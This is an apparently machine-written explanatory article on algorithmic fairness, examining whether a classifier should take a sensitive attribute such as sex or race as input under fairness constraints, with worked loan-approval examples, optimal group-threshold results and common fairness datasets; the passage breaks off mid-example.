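# Using a sensitive attribute as a model input under fairness constraints: effects on accuracy and disparity

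## What does it mean for a model to use a sensitive attribute?

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how a model's predictions differ between groups of people and how to reduce the differences considered unfair. A *sensitive attribute*, s, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. The features, x, are the other information about a person, and the label, y, is the outcome to predict. A *fairness constraint* is a limit a developer places on a measured difference between groups, either while training a model or when adjusting its outputs. A developer who accepts such a constraint must still decide whether the finished model should receive s for each new person.

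A bank that lends to individuals, for example, has records of past borrowers' income, debts, years in work, postal code and sex, and of who repaid. It wants a model that predicts repayment, and it has committed to accepting creditworthy women and creditworthy men at the same rate. The bank can build a formula that takes the applicant's sex as an input, or one that does not. Under this constraint, the formula that omits sex is often no fairer, contrary to what most people would expect. The formula that includes it is usually more accurate, as they would expect, with some exceptions.

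### Where the attribute can enter

"Using sex" could mean four things at this bank. The bank could audit the model by comparing its decisions for women and men, which changes no predictions. It could use the sex of past borrowers during training, to choose weights that satisfy the constraint, and produce a formula that needs only x. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) designed the classifiers in *Fairness Constraints* this way, so that s isn't needed at decision time. The bank could also make sex an input to the formula. Finally, it could leave the formula unchanged and set a *group-specific threshold*, a score cut-off for acceptance that differs between women and men. Even if the score ignores sex, the decision then depends on it, because someone must look up each applicant's sex to know which cut-off applies.

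A model that receives s at prediction time, f(x, s), is *attribute-aware*. A model that does not, f(x), is *attribute-blind*, even if its developer used s in training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls methods that train with s but predict without it "disparate learning processes", and other papers use the terms "awareness" and "unawareness" for the two settings. In the formulation of *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), a blind classifier uses the probability that a person with features x belongs to a given group, and an aware classifier is the special case in which that probability is 0 or 1.

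The *functional form* of a model is the formula that turns a person's data into a prediction, and s is in it if changing s alone can change the prediction. The phrase, as applied to this question, comes from work in 2018 by Luca Oneto, Michele Donini, Massimiliano Pontil and colleagues, specifically from Oneto, Elders and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and accepts anyone whose total exceeds zero, there are three cases to distinguish:

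| Form | What s changes |
|---|---|
| f = w·x | Nothing |
| f = w·x + b_s | The starting score of each group (a group intercept) |
| f = w_s·x + b_s | The starting score and the weight of every feature |

A developer gets the middle form just by adding sex to the data. Software usually represents a category by one-hot encoding, which creates one column per group and puts a 1 in the column of the person's own group and a 0 in the others. A linear model gives each column a weight, so it adds the weight of the "woman" column to every woman's total and the weight of the "man" column to every man's. Those two weights are the intercepts b_s. Because w·x + b_s exceeds zero exactly when w·x exceeds −b_s, the intercept is equivalent to a group-specific threshold on a common score. With an intercept of 0.3 for women and 0 for men, a woman needs a feature score above −0.3 and a man needs one above 0.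 The order of applicants within each sex depends only on w. Unlike a threshold chosen after training, b_s is fitted together with w, so including s can change the other weights too.

Fitting separate weights for each group can change even the ranking within a group. Years in work might count heavily for men and lightly for women, for example, and two women could then swap places. But each group's weights are estimated only from that group's records, which is a problem for a group that makes up one percent of the data. Oneto and colleagues therefore also fit a compromise, w_s = w_0 + v_s, where w_0 is shared and a penalty keeps the group models close to it. Outside linear models, the difference between including s as an input and fitting separate weights is less clear. A decision tree that receives s as one more column can split on sex first and treat income differently on each side, so including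 s already permits much of what separate weights permit.

### Measuring the disparity

Suppose the bank tests its model on 100 women and 100 men whose repayment it can check.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 28 | 48 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, accepted | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 48 | 28 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

The model is right about 76 people in each group, so its accuracy is equal. By every measure below it is nonetheless unequal.

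*Demographic parity* requires predictions to be statistically independent of group, which for yes-or-no decisions means equal acceptance rates. The bank accepts 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. The *p-% rule* gives the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's. Here it is 40/60, or 67%, where 100% is parity. Zafar and colleagues note that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a benchmark of 80%, which this model does not meet. They always divide the smaller rate by the larger, so their ratio cannot exceed 100%. Lipton and colleagues always divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, so their ratio can exceed 100%, and some of their results are 102% or 105%.

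*Equal opportunity* requires equal acceptance rates across groups only among people whose true label is positive, here those who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it together with the stricter *equalized odds*, which also requires equal acceptance rates among people whose true label is negative. Among those who would repay, the model accepts 28 of 40 women (70%) and 48 of 60 men (80%). The absolute gap between these true positive rates, called the *difference in equal opportunity* (DEO), is 0.10, where 0 is parity. Among those who would default, the model accepts 12 of 60 women (20%) and 12 of 40 men (30%), so it violates both requirements of equalized odds. Papers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways. Oneto and colleagues average them, which gives 0.10 here, while *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware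 machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, which gives 0.20.

The best-known dispute over such gaps concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) reports that the news organization ProPublica looked at defendants who did not go on to reoffend and found that the tool had scored 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as high-risk (the false positive rate). The developer replied that the tool's predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, which is a different fairness criterion.

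The choice of measure matters because the measures can conflict. A perfect model of the bank's applicants would accept only the 40 women and 60 men who would repay. Its DEO would be 0, but its p-% would be 67%. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. They also object that it allows a lender to pick good risks among men but choose carelessly among women, provided the acceptance rates match. Their own criteria avoid both problems but depend on the labels being correct. When the labels record biased past decisions, Zafar and colleagues find equal acceptance rates a more attractive goal, since matching the labels would repeat the bias.

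### Imposing a constraint

Developers can pursue a fairness criterion before, during or after training. Before training, they alter the data, for instance by changing some past refusals of women into acceptances, and then fit an ordinary model. During training, they add a fairness constraint to the optimization. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) choose the model with the lowest average loss among those whose losses on the two groups' positive examples differ by at most a tolerance ε. If the loss counts mistakes and ε is 0, this constraint is equal opportunity. Acceptance rates are hard to optimize because they jump whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off, so practical methods constrain smoother substitutes. Donini and colleagues match the groups' average scores among positive examples, and Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance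 between s and the distance from the decision boundary. A model can satisfy the substitute constraint exactly and still show a gap in the rates. After training, Hardt and colleagues choose group-specific thresholds for an existing score that meet the criterion with the least loss of accuracy. Their method needs s for every new applicant, so its entries in Donini and colleagues' results table are blank wherever the model does not receive s.

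### Why leaving the attribute out does not give parity

The simplest policy is to delete s and impose no fairness constraint. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective, because other features can reveal the attribute. A permitted feature that carries information about s is a *proxy*. Postal code is the standard proxy for race. Oneto and colleagues trained a model to predict people's sex from the other features in Adult, a census dataset common in this research. It was right for about 88% of them, compared with 67% for guessing "man" every time. Some of that success is trivial. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) treats marital status in Adult as revealing a person's sex. Proxies can also be weak. Lipton and colleagues studied the records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme, where the other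 features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Deleting the proxies as well discards the legitimate information that most of them carry. In a loan example from *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026), race is sensitive, wealth is an acceptable ground for a decision, and postal code is ambiguous. A cautious lender who blocks postal code may lose some ability to predict default.

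A blind model is certain to accept women and men at equal rates only if its features, taken together, carry no information about sex. That condition is hard to meet, because a feature can be a proxy for sex without looking like one. In the bank's table, 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay. Any feature that closely tracked repayment would therefore differ between the sexes, and a blind model that relied on it would accept men at a higher rate.

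### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The effect of adding s to a model depends on whether the model is trained under a fairness constraint. Without a constraint, training sets the intercepts b_s to the values that best fit the labels. If women in the records repaid less often than men with similar features, women get a lower intercept and the gap in acceptance widens. Under a constraint, training can use the same intercepts to close the gap. Donini and colleagues found that adding s tended to raise the DEO of their ordinary classifiers and lower that of their constrained ones. A comparison of models with and without s is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether a constraint was active. Oneto and colleagues tested s and the constraint in every combination, which lets readers see the effect of each separately.

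The best possible f(x, s) can never have higher error than the best possible f(x) under the same constraint, because f(x, s) does not have to depend on s. This guarantee assumes that the true distribution of the population is known, so it doesn't extend to a model fitted to a few thousand records. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) reports a wider performance gap between blind and aware versions of its methods on COMPAS data than on its other dataset, and suggests that the small number of COMPAS records made the required probabilities hard to estimate.

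### The recurring datasets

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a handful of public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness, of which 118 used Adult, 81 COMPAS, 35 German Credit, 26 Communities and Crime, 17 Law School and 14 MovieLens. The dataset sizes below come from Le Quy and colleagues and, for MovieLens, from its publisher, the research group GroupLens, in *ml 100k README* and *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003).

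| Dataset | Task | Size | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict whether a US resident earned over $50,000 (1994) | 48,842 people | Sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | Predict reoffending within two years, Broward County, Florida | 7,214 defendants | Race, sex |
| German Credit | Predict whether a borrower is a good credit risk (1973–1975) | 1,000 borrowers | Age, sex |
| Law School | Predict whether a US student passes the bar exam | 20,798 students | Race, sex |
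| Communities and Crime | Predict a US community's rate of violent crime | 1,994 communities | Race |
| MovieLens | Predict users' ratings of films | 100K: 943 users, 1,682 films; 1M: 6,000 users, 4,000 films | Gender, age |

The groups' recorded outcomes differ before anyone trains a model. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) reports the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable labels as a percentage of the other group's: 36% in Adult by sex, 67% in Law School by race, 79% in German Credit by age and 80% in COMPAS by race. A predictor that matched every label in Adult would score 36% on the p-% rule, so demographic parity is a much more demanding constraint on Adult than on COMPAS.

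Each dataset also has defects that limit what a result on it can prove. The $50,000 threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and both accuracy and fairness are sensitive to where it is set. The COMPAS labels record new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. Fabris and colleagues point out that sex cannot be recovered from German Credit, because the same code covers single men and also women who were married, divorced or separated. Many papers report results by sex anyway, and those results deserve little weight. The name "Law School" is ambiguous. The PLS paper uses the student survey to predict first-year grades instead of bar exam results, and *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses the name for a different dataset of more than 100,000 applications from 2005 to 2007, where the task is to predict admission.

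## Why can the attribute help once a fairness constraint is active?

An attribute-aware rule can ignore s, so the set of aware rules contains every attribute-blind rule. A constraint such as equal acceptance rates depends only on who gets accepted, so a blind rule that satisfies it also does so when counted as an aware rule. Therefore, for any permitted disparity, the lowest error among aware rules is no higher than the lowest among blind rules. The same holds for the lowest disparity at any permitted error.

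This containment argument rests on several assumptions. It measures error on the true population, not on a sample. The aware learner must be able to express the blind rules. A linear model w·x + b_s can do this by giving both groups the same intercept, and a decision tree can do it by never splitting on s. The constraint must limit only outcomes, because the extra rules are unavailable if a law also forbids decisions that depend on s. Training must also find the best rule, which it may not do because practical methods minimize smooth substitutes for the error and the disparity. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* shows that the best rule for the substitutes can differ from the best rule for the real objective. It gives a condition on the slopes of the two substitute losses at zero under which the decisions agree, and verifies the condition for fairness-aware versions of the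 logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

Containment implies that using the attribute s cannot hurt in the ideal case, but it may not help. Lipton and colleagues note that if the other features determine s exactly, a blind rule can compute s from them and copy any aware rule, so the attribute makes no difference. Without a constraint, the best aware rule and the best blind rule are also the same if s adds no information about the label beyond what x provides.

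Under a constraint, s can be valuable even then. With s coded 0 or 1 and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the optimal aware rule for demographic parity in *Surrogate Losses* accepts a person when

η(x, s) − ½ − λ(s − c) > 0

Here η(x, s) is the probability of a positive label, λ sets how heavily disparity counts against accuracy, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The attribute s is evidence about the label in η(x, s), and in the last term it determines whether the person's group gets a higher or lower threshold. If s adds no information about the label beyond x, it drops out of η(x, s) but remains in the last term as long as λ is not 0.

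The same relation holds when the model predicts a number. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) treats the aware problem as the special case of the blind problem in which x includes s. A noisy record of s gives a problem between the two, which becomes the blind problem if the record is pure noise and the aware problem if it is always correct. The paper therefore judges blind methods against aware models, using the aware models' error as the empirical lower bound at each level of disparity.

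### What a linear model gains

Linear models show where the extra freedom comes from. As a substitute for equal opportunity, Donini and colleagues require the same average score among both groups' positive examples. For a linear score w·x, the average score of a set of people is simply the score of their average feature vector. If u is the average feature vector of the positives in one group minus that of the positives in the other, the condition is

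w·u = 0

Geometrically, the weight vector must be at right angles to the gap between the groups. Suppose a bank finds these averages among past borrowers who repaid:

| | Men | Women | Gap u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Years in work | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| s (1 for men, 0 for women) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model does not receive s, the condition is 10w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −5w₁. A model that adds one point for each extra thousand dollars of income must subtract five points for each extra year of work, even if a long work history predicts repayment. With income as the only feature, the condition would be 10w₁ = 0, so everyone would get the same score.

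If the model receives s, the condition becomes 10w₁ + 2w₂ + w_s = 0. The bank can then choose any w₁ and w₂, because setting w_s = −(10w₁ + 2w₂) cancels the gap they produce. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, for example, w_s is −16. This has the same effect as subtracting 10 from every man's income and 2 from his years in work, then scoring everyone with the same weights.

In general, a blind model with d features has d weights, and the fairness constraint imposes one equation on them, which removes one degree of freedom. An aware model has an additional weight on s that can be set to satisfy this equation, so the d weights on the useful features stay free.

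Donini and colleagues impose the constraint by a substitution of this kind. They solve w·u = 0 for the weight of one feature, i, and replace every other feature x_j with x_j − x_i·u_j/u_i. Any ordinary linear method trained on the rewritten data, which has one fewer feature, then satisfies the constraint. They eliminate the feature with the largest gap, but any feature with a nonzero gap would work. When the eliminated feature is s, the rewritten features are x_j − s·u_j, which is the subtraction in the bank's example. Setting the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues to zero leads to the same algebra, except that the averages are taken over everyone, not only the positives.

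The blind model loses no accuracy if the best unconstrained weights already satisfy w·u = 0. It may lose little by giving up the direction u if dozens of features carry overlapping information about repayment. The loss is large when the features that best predict the label are also those on which the groups differ most.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal true positive rates in either blind or aware models. Suppose every creditworthy man scores 0.2, while half of the creditworthy women score 1.0 and the other half −0.6. Both averages are 0.2, but with a cut-off at zero the bank accepts all of the creditworthy men and only half of the creditworthy women.

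Donini and colleagues prove that the DEO is at most half the gap in average scores plus a quantity Δ̂, which bounds this discrepancy. Δ̂ reflects how far the average score in each group lies from the average decision, with decisions counted as +1 or −1. In the example just given, Δ̂ and the DEO are both 0.5. On their five real datasets, Δ̂ was between 0.03 and 0.06, so the approximation was much better than in this extreme case. An aware linear model could still do better in principle. Its weight on s shifts a whole group's scores up or down, and the developer could choose the shift that equalizes the rates themselves instead of the average scores.

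### Why group-specific thresholds are optimal

Lipton and colleagues prove that when the true probabilities are known, shifting the cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to meet a limit on the difference in acceptance rates. The proof starts from how much changing one decision lowers expected accuracy. If an applicant will repay a loan with probability p, the bank is right with probability p if it accepts and 1 − p if it refuses. Making the decision that is less likely to be right therefore lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|. This loss is 0 for an applicant at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.9 at p = 0.95.

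Suppose the bank's most accurate decisions accept men at a higher rate than women. It can narrow the gap by refusing some of the men it would have accepted or by accepting some of the women it would have refused. It loses the least accuracy by starting with the accepted men who have the lowest p and the refused women who have the highest p. If it works through both groups in this order, it raises the cut-off for men and lowers it for women.

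The formal argument first fixes the share of each group that the bank accepts. A rule's expected number of correct decisions equals the number from refusing everyone, plus the sum of 2p − 1 over the people it accepts. For fixed shares, that sum is largest when the bank accepts the people with the highest p in each group, which means using one threshold per group. This holds for every pair of shares, including the best pair that the constraint permits. Lipton and colleagues state the result in Proposition 3 for a cap on the gap in acceptance rates and for the p-% rule, which generally lead to different thresholds.

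Their Theorem 4 compares this rule with a blind one. Suppose a blind rule accepts the same share of women and the same share of men as the threshold rule, but not the same people. Within each group, the blind rule then replaces some people above the threshold with an equal number below it. Each replacement lowers expected accuracy, so the two rules can be equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

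The theorem holds fixed the share of each group accepted, but the best blind rule may well accept different shares from the best aware rule. For example, the blind rule could accept 45% of each group and the aware rule 50%. The best aware rule is still at least as accurate as the blind rule, because it is at least as accurate as a threshold rule that accepts 45% of each group, which is in turn at least as accurate as the blind rule.

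Lipton and colleagues show that thresholds remain optimal under exact parity even when the bank can lend to only a fixed share of all applicants. Thresholds also remain optimal under a "do no harm" condition, which requires the bank to keep accepting every member of the disadvantaged group whom it would have accepted without the constraint. The condition's only effect is to cap the disadvantaged group's threshold.

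### A worked example

Groups A and B have 100 people each. Each person's chance of success is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2, and the decision maker knows it.

| Chance of success | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 60 |

Group membership adds nothing to prediction here, because a person with a chance of 0.6 has that chance in either group. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with a chance of 0.8 or 0.6. It accepts 70 people in A and 40 in B, and its expected accuracy is 76% in each group.

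Now suppose the acceptance rates must be equal. The rule has a gap of 30 people to close, and three kinds of change would help:

| Change | Cost per person | People available |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse A's 0.6s | 0.2 | 20 |
| Refuse A's 0.8s | 0.6 | 50 |
| Accept B's 0.2s | 0.6 | 60 |

The step that reduces accuracy least is to refuse all twenty of A's 0.6s, which lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 4. A then has ten more acceptances than B. Accepting ten of B's 0.2s closes that gap and lowers the expected number by another 6. Both groups now have an acceptance rate of 50%, and the expected number of correct decisions has fallen from 152 to 142 out of 200, or 71%, which is the highest any rule with equal acceptance rates can achieve.

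Another rule could refuse ten people at 0.8 in group A instead of accepting ten people at 0.2 in group B, which lowers accuracy by the same amount. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 40%, and accuracy would again be 71%. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either rule, although twenty people would get a different decision.

Lipton and colleagues' proof doesn't cover ties like this one because it assumes that p varies smoothly from person to person. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) drop that assumption in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*. Their optimal rule may choose at random which people exactly at the threshold to accept. In the 50% solution, B's threshold is 0.2, and the rule accepts one in six of the sixty people at that threshold.

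In the example, s provides no evidence about success, but the constrained rule needs it to treat the groups differently. The rule rejects people in A with a 0.6 chance of success and accepts people in B with the same chance. A blind rule based only on these chances must treat these people alike, and the next section calculates the resulting loss.

### What each step toward parity costs

The gap in the example does not close at a constant price. The first 20 percentage points cost 2 points of accuracy, and the last 10 cost 3:

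| Acceptance in A | Acceptance in B | p-% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 71% |

A decision maker who accepts the 80% benchmark would give up 2 points of accuracy instead of 5. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove that this pattern holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and similar measures. The lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted disparity, so each further equal reduction in disparity adds at least as much error as the one before.

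They also give the thresholds explicitly. Let π_A and π_B be the two groups' shares of the population, and let A be the group with the higher acceptance rate. Under demographic parity the optimal rule accepts

- members of A when p > ½ + t/(2π_A)
- members of B when p > ½ − t/(2π_B)

The constant t is the accuracy lost for each further unit of the gap that the rule closes. It must be the same in both groups, because otherwise the decision maker could close the same gap with less loss of accuracy by making fewer changes in the group where t is higher and more in the other. In the worked example, each group is half of the population and t is 0.3, which puts the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2. This value of t matches the table, where closing the last 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 3 points.

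The formula includes the group shares because changing one decision moves a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's. A change in the small group therefore narrows the gap in acceptance rates more for the same loss of accuracy, so that group's threshold moves further from one half. If A were 90% of the population and t were 0.03, the thresholds would be about 0.52 for A and 0.35 for B.

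These formulas suggest a simple procedure. The developer first trains an unconstrained model, with s as an input, to estimate p, then searches for the t closest to zero that brings the disparity within the tolerance. Because the disparity never rises as t increases, the developer can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval.

Alternatively, the developer can build the thresholds into training. Zeng and colleagues show how to resample the data so that the most accurate unconstrained rule on the new data is the optimal fair rule on the original population. If a group's threshold should be τ, its positive examples get a weight of 1 − τ and its negative examples get τ. For group A in the worked example, τ is 0.8, so positives get a weight of 0.2 and negatives get 0.8. Among people with a 0.8 chance of being positive, there are four positives for every negative. After reweighting, positives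 and negatives have equal total weight, so the chance in the new data is 0.5, which is the usual cut-off.

In this form, the method depends on the model receiving the sensitive attribute s. After reweighting, two people who differ only in s can have different apparent chances of a positive outcome, but a model without s would have to give them the same prediction.

### From acceptance rates to equal opportunity

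Lipton and colleagues note that their results do not apply directly to equal opportunity. Under that criterion, the best rule that uses the attribute again has one threshold per group, at different values. Zeng and colleagues credit earlier papers with deriving such rules, and their 2022 report adds explicit thresholds for any permitted level of disparity.

Changing a decision now has a different effect on the constraint. Accepting one more person with a chance p raises the group's expected number of true positives by p, so accepting people with low chances does little to close the gap. The relevant measure is therefore the expected accuracy loss per true positive gained or lost, |2p − 1|/p. This ratio is smallest for the accepted people with the lowest p and the refused people with the highest p. The changes that lose the least accuracy per true positive are thus still the ones nearest the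 original cut-off, and making them in order still produces a threshold.

In the worked example, group A has 58 expected successes and group B has 40. The unconstrained rule accepts 52 of A's and 28 of B's, so the true positive rates are about 90% and 70%. Refusing a member of A with a 0.6 probability of success loses 0.2 expected correct decisions and removes 0.6 expected true positives. Accepting a member of B with a 0.2 probability loses 0.6 expected correct decisions and adds only 0.2 expected true positives. The best rule with equal true positive rates therefore keeps B's decisions unchanged and refuses nineteen of the twenty members of A with a 0.6 probability, which lowers A's rate to 70%. This rule's accuracy is 74.1%.

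Equal opportunity thus lowers accuracy by 1.9 points here, compared with 5 for demographic parity. More members of A than of B would succeed, and equal acceptance rates require the rule to override that difference. Equal opportunity overrides less of it. However, it reaches parity only by refusing people in A, so nobody in B gains. A rule can be optimal despite this outcome, because the optimality results are based only on accuracy and the size of the gap.

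Zeng and colleagues write the thresholds as m_A/(2m_A − t) for A and m_B/(2m_B + t) for B, where m_A is the share of the whole population who belong to A and would succeed, and m_B is the same for B. In the example, m_A is 0.29, m_B is 0.20 and t is about 0.097, so the thresholds are 0.6 for A and about 0.40 for B. No one in B has a chance of success between 0.2 and 0.6, so the lower threshold doesn't change any decisions in that group.

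For exact demographic parity among any number of groups, Zeng and colleagues' 2024 paper sets a separate threshold for each group, ½ + t_s/(2π_s), where the constants t_s sum to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* covers approximate parity across combinations of attributes. Two sexes and five racial categories, for instance, make ten combined groups, so an aware rule for demographic parity can need ten thresholds. Each combined group needs enough records to estimate its own probabilities.

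### Predicting a number instead of a decision

Some models predict a quantity, such as a salary, and a developer may want the whole distribution of predictions to be the same for women and men. This is demographic parity for regression. For aware models the most accurate solution, measured by mean squared error, has an explicit formula, which Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, quote from earlier work:

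f*(x, s) = Σ_s′ π_s′ Q_s′(F_s(η(x, s)))

Here η(x, s) is the best prediction without a constraint. The function F_s converts it into a rank, the share of the person's own group with a prediction at or below it. The function Q_s′ returns the prediction at a given rank in group s′. The formula takes a person's rank within their own group, finds the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

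Suppose a woman's predicted salary is $45,000, which puts her at the 70th percentile among women, and the 70th percentile among men is $55,000. If the groups are equally large, she and the man at the 70th percentile both get a prediction of $50,000. If men are 80% of the population, both get $53,000. The two groups then have the same prediction at every rank, so their distributions match.

The formula requires that no single value of η account for a positive share of a group, since people with tied predictions would have no definite rank. Under that assumption, the constraint changes how women compare with men but never reverses the order of two people in the same group. Within a group, a higher η means a higher rank, and a higher rank never leads to a lower prediction.

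For two groups, the added mean squared error is π_A·π_B times the average squared gap between predictions at the same rank, where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population. If men's predictions were $10,000 higher at every rank and the groups were equal in size, every prediction would move by $5,000. The added error does not depend on how well the remaining features predict sex.

A developer can also reduce disparity without requiring exact parity. Generali Lince and colleagues do this by adding a penalty for disparity, with a weight λ. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two groups' predictions, an aware model moves every prediction the same fraction of the way toward f*, namely λ/(λ + π_A·π_B). With equal-sized groups and λ = 0.25, that fraction is one half. If the penalty instead measures how much of the two distributions fails to overlap, the model gives a matched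 pair of people the same prediction when their predictions are already close, and leaves both unchanged when they are far apart. The groups' extremes can therefore stay as unequal as before.

The regression formula also solves the yes-or-no problem. Divol and Gaucher report that, for aware models, the optimal classifier under demographic parity accepts exactly those people whose f* is at least one half. The worked example shows how this works, if ties in rank are broken at random:

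| Place in own group, from the top | Chance in A | Chance in B | Average, f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 21–40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 41–50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 51–70 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 71–100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The top 40 in each group are clearly above one half, and everyone from place 51 down is below it. Places 41 to 50 are exactly at one half, so accepting 40% of each group was as accurate as accepting 50%.

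Each row pairs people by their rank within their own group, and a model without s as an input cannot compute that rank unless the other features reveal the group. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best blind regression does not, in general, preserve the order of people within a group, and they report having no comparable explicit formula for that regression.

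## What does a constrained model do when the attribute is withheld?

A model that does not receive s can still estimate from the other features how likely a person is to belong to each group. Under a fairness constraint, the most accurate model without s uses this estimate to raise or lower each person's cut-off.

### The best blind rule

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the form of this rule. For demographic parity, it accepts a person with features x when

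η(x) − c − λ(P(A | x) − c′) > 0

- η(x) is the probability of a positive label given x, for example that an applicant with these features will repay.
- c is the cut-off without a constraint, which is ½ if both kinds of mistake count equally.
- P(A | x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to A, the group with the higher acceptance rate.
- c′ is the value of P(A | x) at which the constraint leaves the cut-off unchanged. If the constraint limits the difference between acceptance rates, c′ is A's share of the population.
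- λ is again the weight on disparity, which is 0 without a constraint and grows as the constraint tightens.

Each person's cut-off is therefore c + λ(P(A | x) − c′). Applicants whose features are typical of A need a higher chance of repaying to be accepted, and those whose features are typical of B need a lower one. In the aware rule, P(A | x) is always 1 or 0, so each group has a single cut-off. If x fully reveals s, this is also true of the blind rule, and the two rules are the same. If x carries no information about s, P(A | x) equals A's share for everyone and the correction disappears. No correction is needed because every blind rule then accepts both groups at the same rate.

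The probability P(A | x) enters the formula because it determines how much a decision is expected to change the gap. Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. Accepting a person with features x raises A's acceptance rate if the person belongs to A and B's rate if not. The expected change in the gap is proportional to

P(A | x)/π_A − P(B | x)/π_B

which for two groups equals (P(A | x) − π_A)/(π_A·π_B). The last term of the rule is thus a charge for decisions that are likely to widen the gap and a credit for decisions that are likely to narrow it.

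For the p-% rule, only c′ changes. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives a formula for c′ that yields 0.56 instead of 0.5 when the groups are equal in size and the benchmark is 80%. For equal opportunity, the decision rule uses the probability of belonging to A among people who have features x and a positive label. It also multiplies the correction by η(x)/π, where π is the overall share of positive labels, because accepting someone who is unlikely to have a positive label hardly changes a true positive rate.

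Menon and Williamson derived their rule by treating a fairness measure as a score for how badly the decisions predict the group. Suppose a bank accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, and someone guesses that everyone accepted is a man and everyone refused is a woman. The guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 40% of the women, an average of 40%. The gap in acceptance rates always equals 1 minus twice this average, here 0.2. When the acceptance rates are equal, the average is 50%, so the decisions predict sex no better than a coin toss. A constrained learner must therefore make decisions that predict the label well but the group badly. How much accuracy it loses depends on how closely the probabilities of the label and of group membership are aligned.

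The rule also suggests a way to train a blind model. The developer fits one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combines their outputs in the formula. The formula uses the predicted probability of group membership rather than a yes-or-no guess. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) proves that this procedure approaches the best blind rule as the data grow, provided that both models converge to the true probabilities.

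Alternatively, the developer can build the personal cut-offs into the training costs, as *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* does. The weights follow the same formula as in the reweighting method for aware models, except that the cut-off τ varies with x instead of only with the group.

### The worked example without the attribute

In the earlier example, group A has 50 people with a 0.8 chance of success, 20 with a 0.6 chance and 30 with a 0.2 chance. Group B has 20, 20 and 60 people with those same chances. The most accurate unconstrained rule is 76% accurate, and the best rule that uses group membership and accepts both groups at equal rates is 71% accurate.

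Suppose a blind rule receives only each person's chance of success. Accepting all the 0.8s adds 30 more acceptances in A than in B, and accepting all the 0.2s adds 30 more in B than in A. The acceptance rates are therefore equal only if the rule accepts the same fraction of the 0.8s as of the 0.2s. Compared with refusing both types, accepting them all loses 12 expected correct decisions, because the 70 people at 0.8 add 42 and the 90 people at 0.2 lose 54. The best rule accepts only the 0.6s, who are equally common in both groups. It accepts 20% of each group, rejects all the strongest candidates and is right 55% of the time, only 4 points more than refusing everyone.

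Five in seven of the people who score 0.8 belong to A, compared with half of those who score 0.6 and a third of those who score 0.2. With λ at 1.6, Menon and Williamson's formula sets their cut-offs at 0.84, 0.50 and 0.23 respectively, so only the people who score 0.6 exceed theirs. The decisions are the same for any λ between 1.4 and 1.8.

Now add a proxy, such as postal code, that points to the correct group for 80% of the people in each group and carries no other information. There are six types of applicant, and the best rule has a λ of about 0.73:

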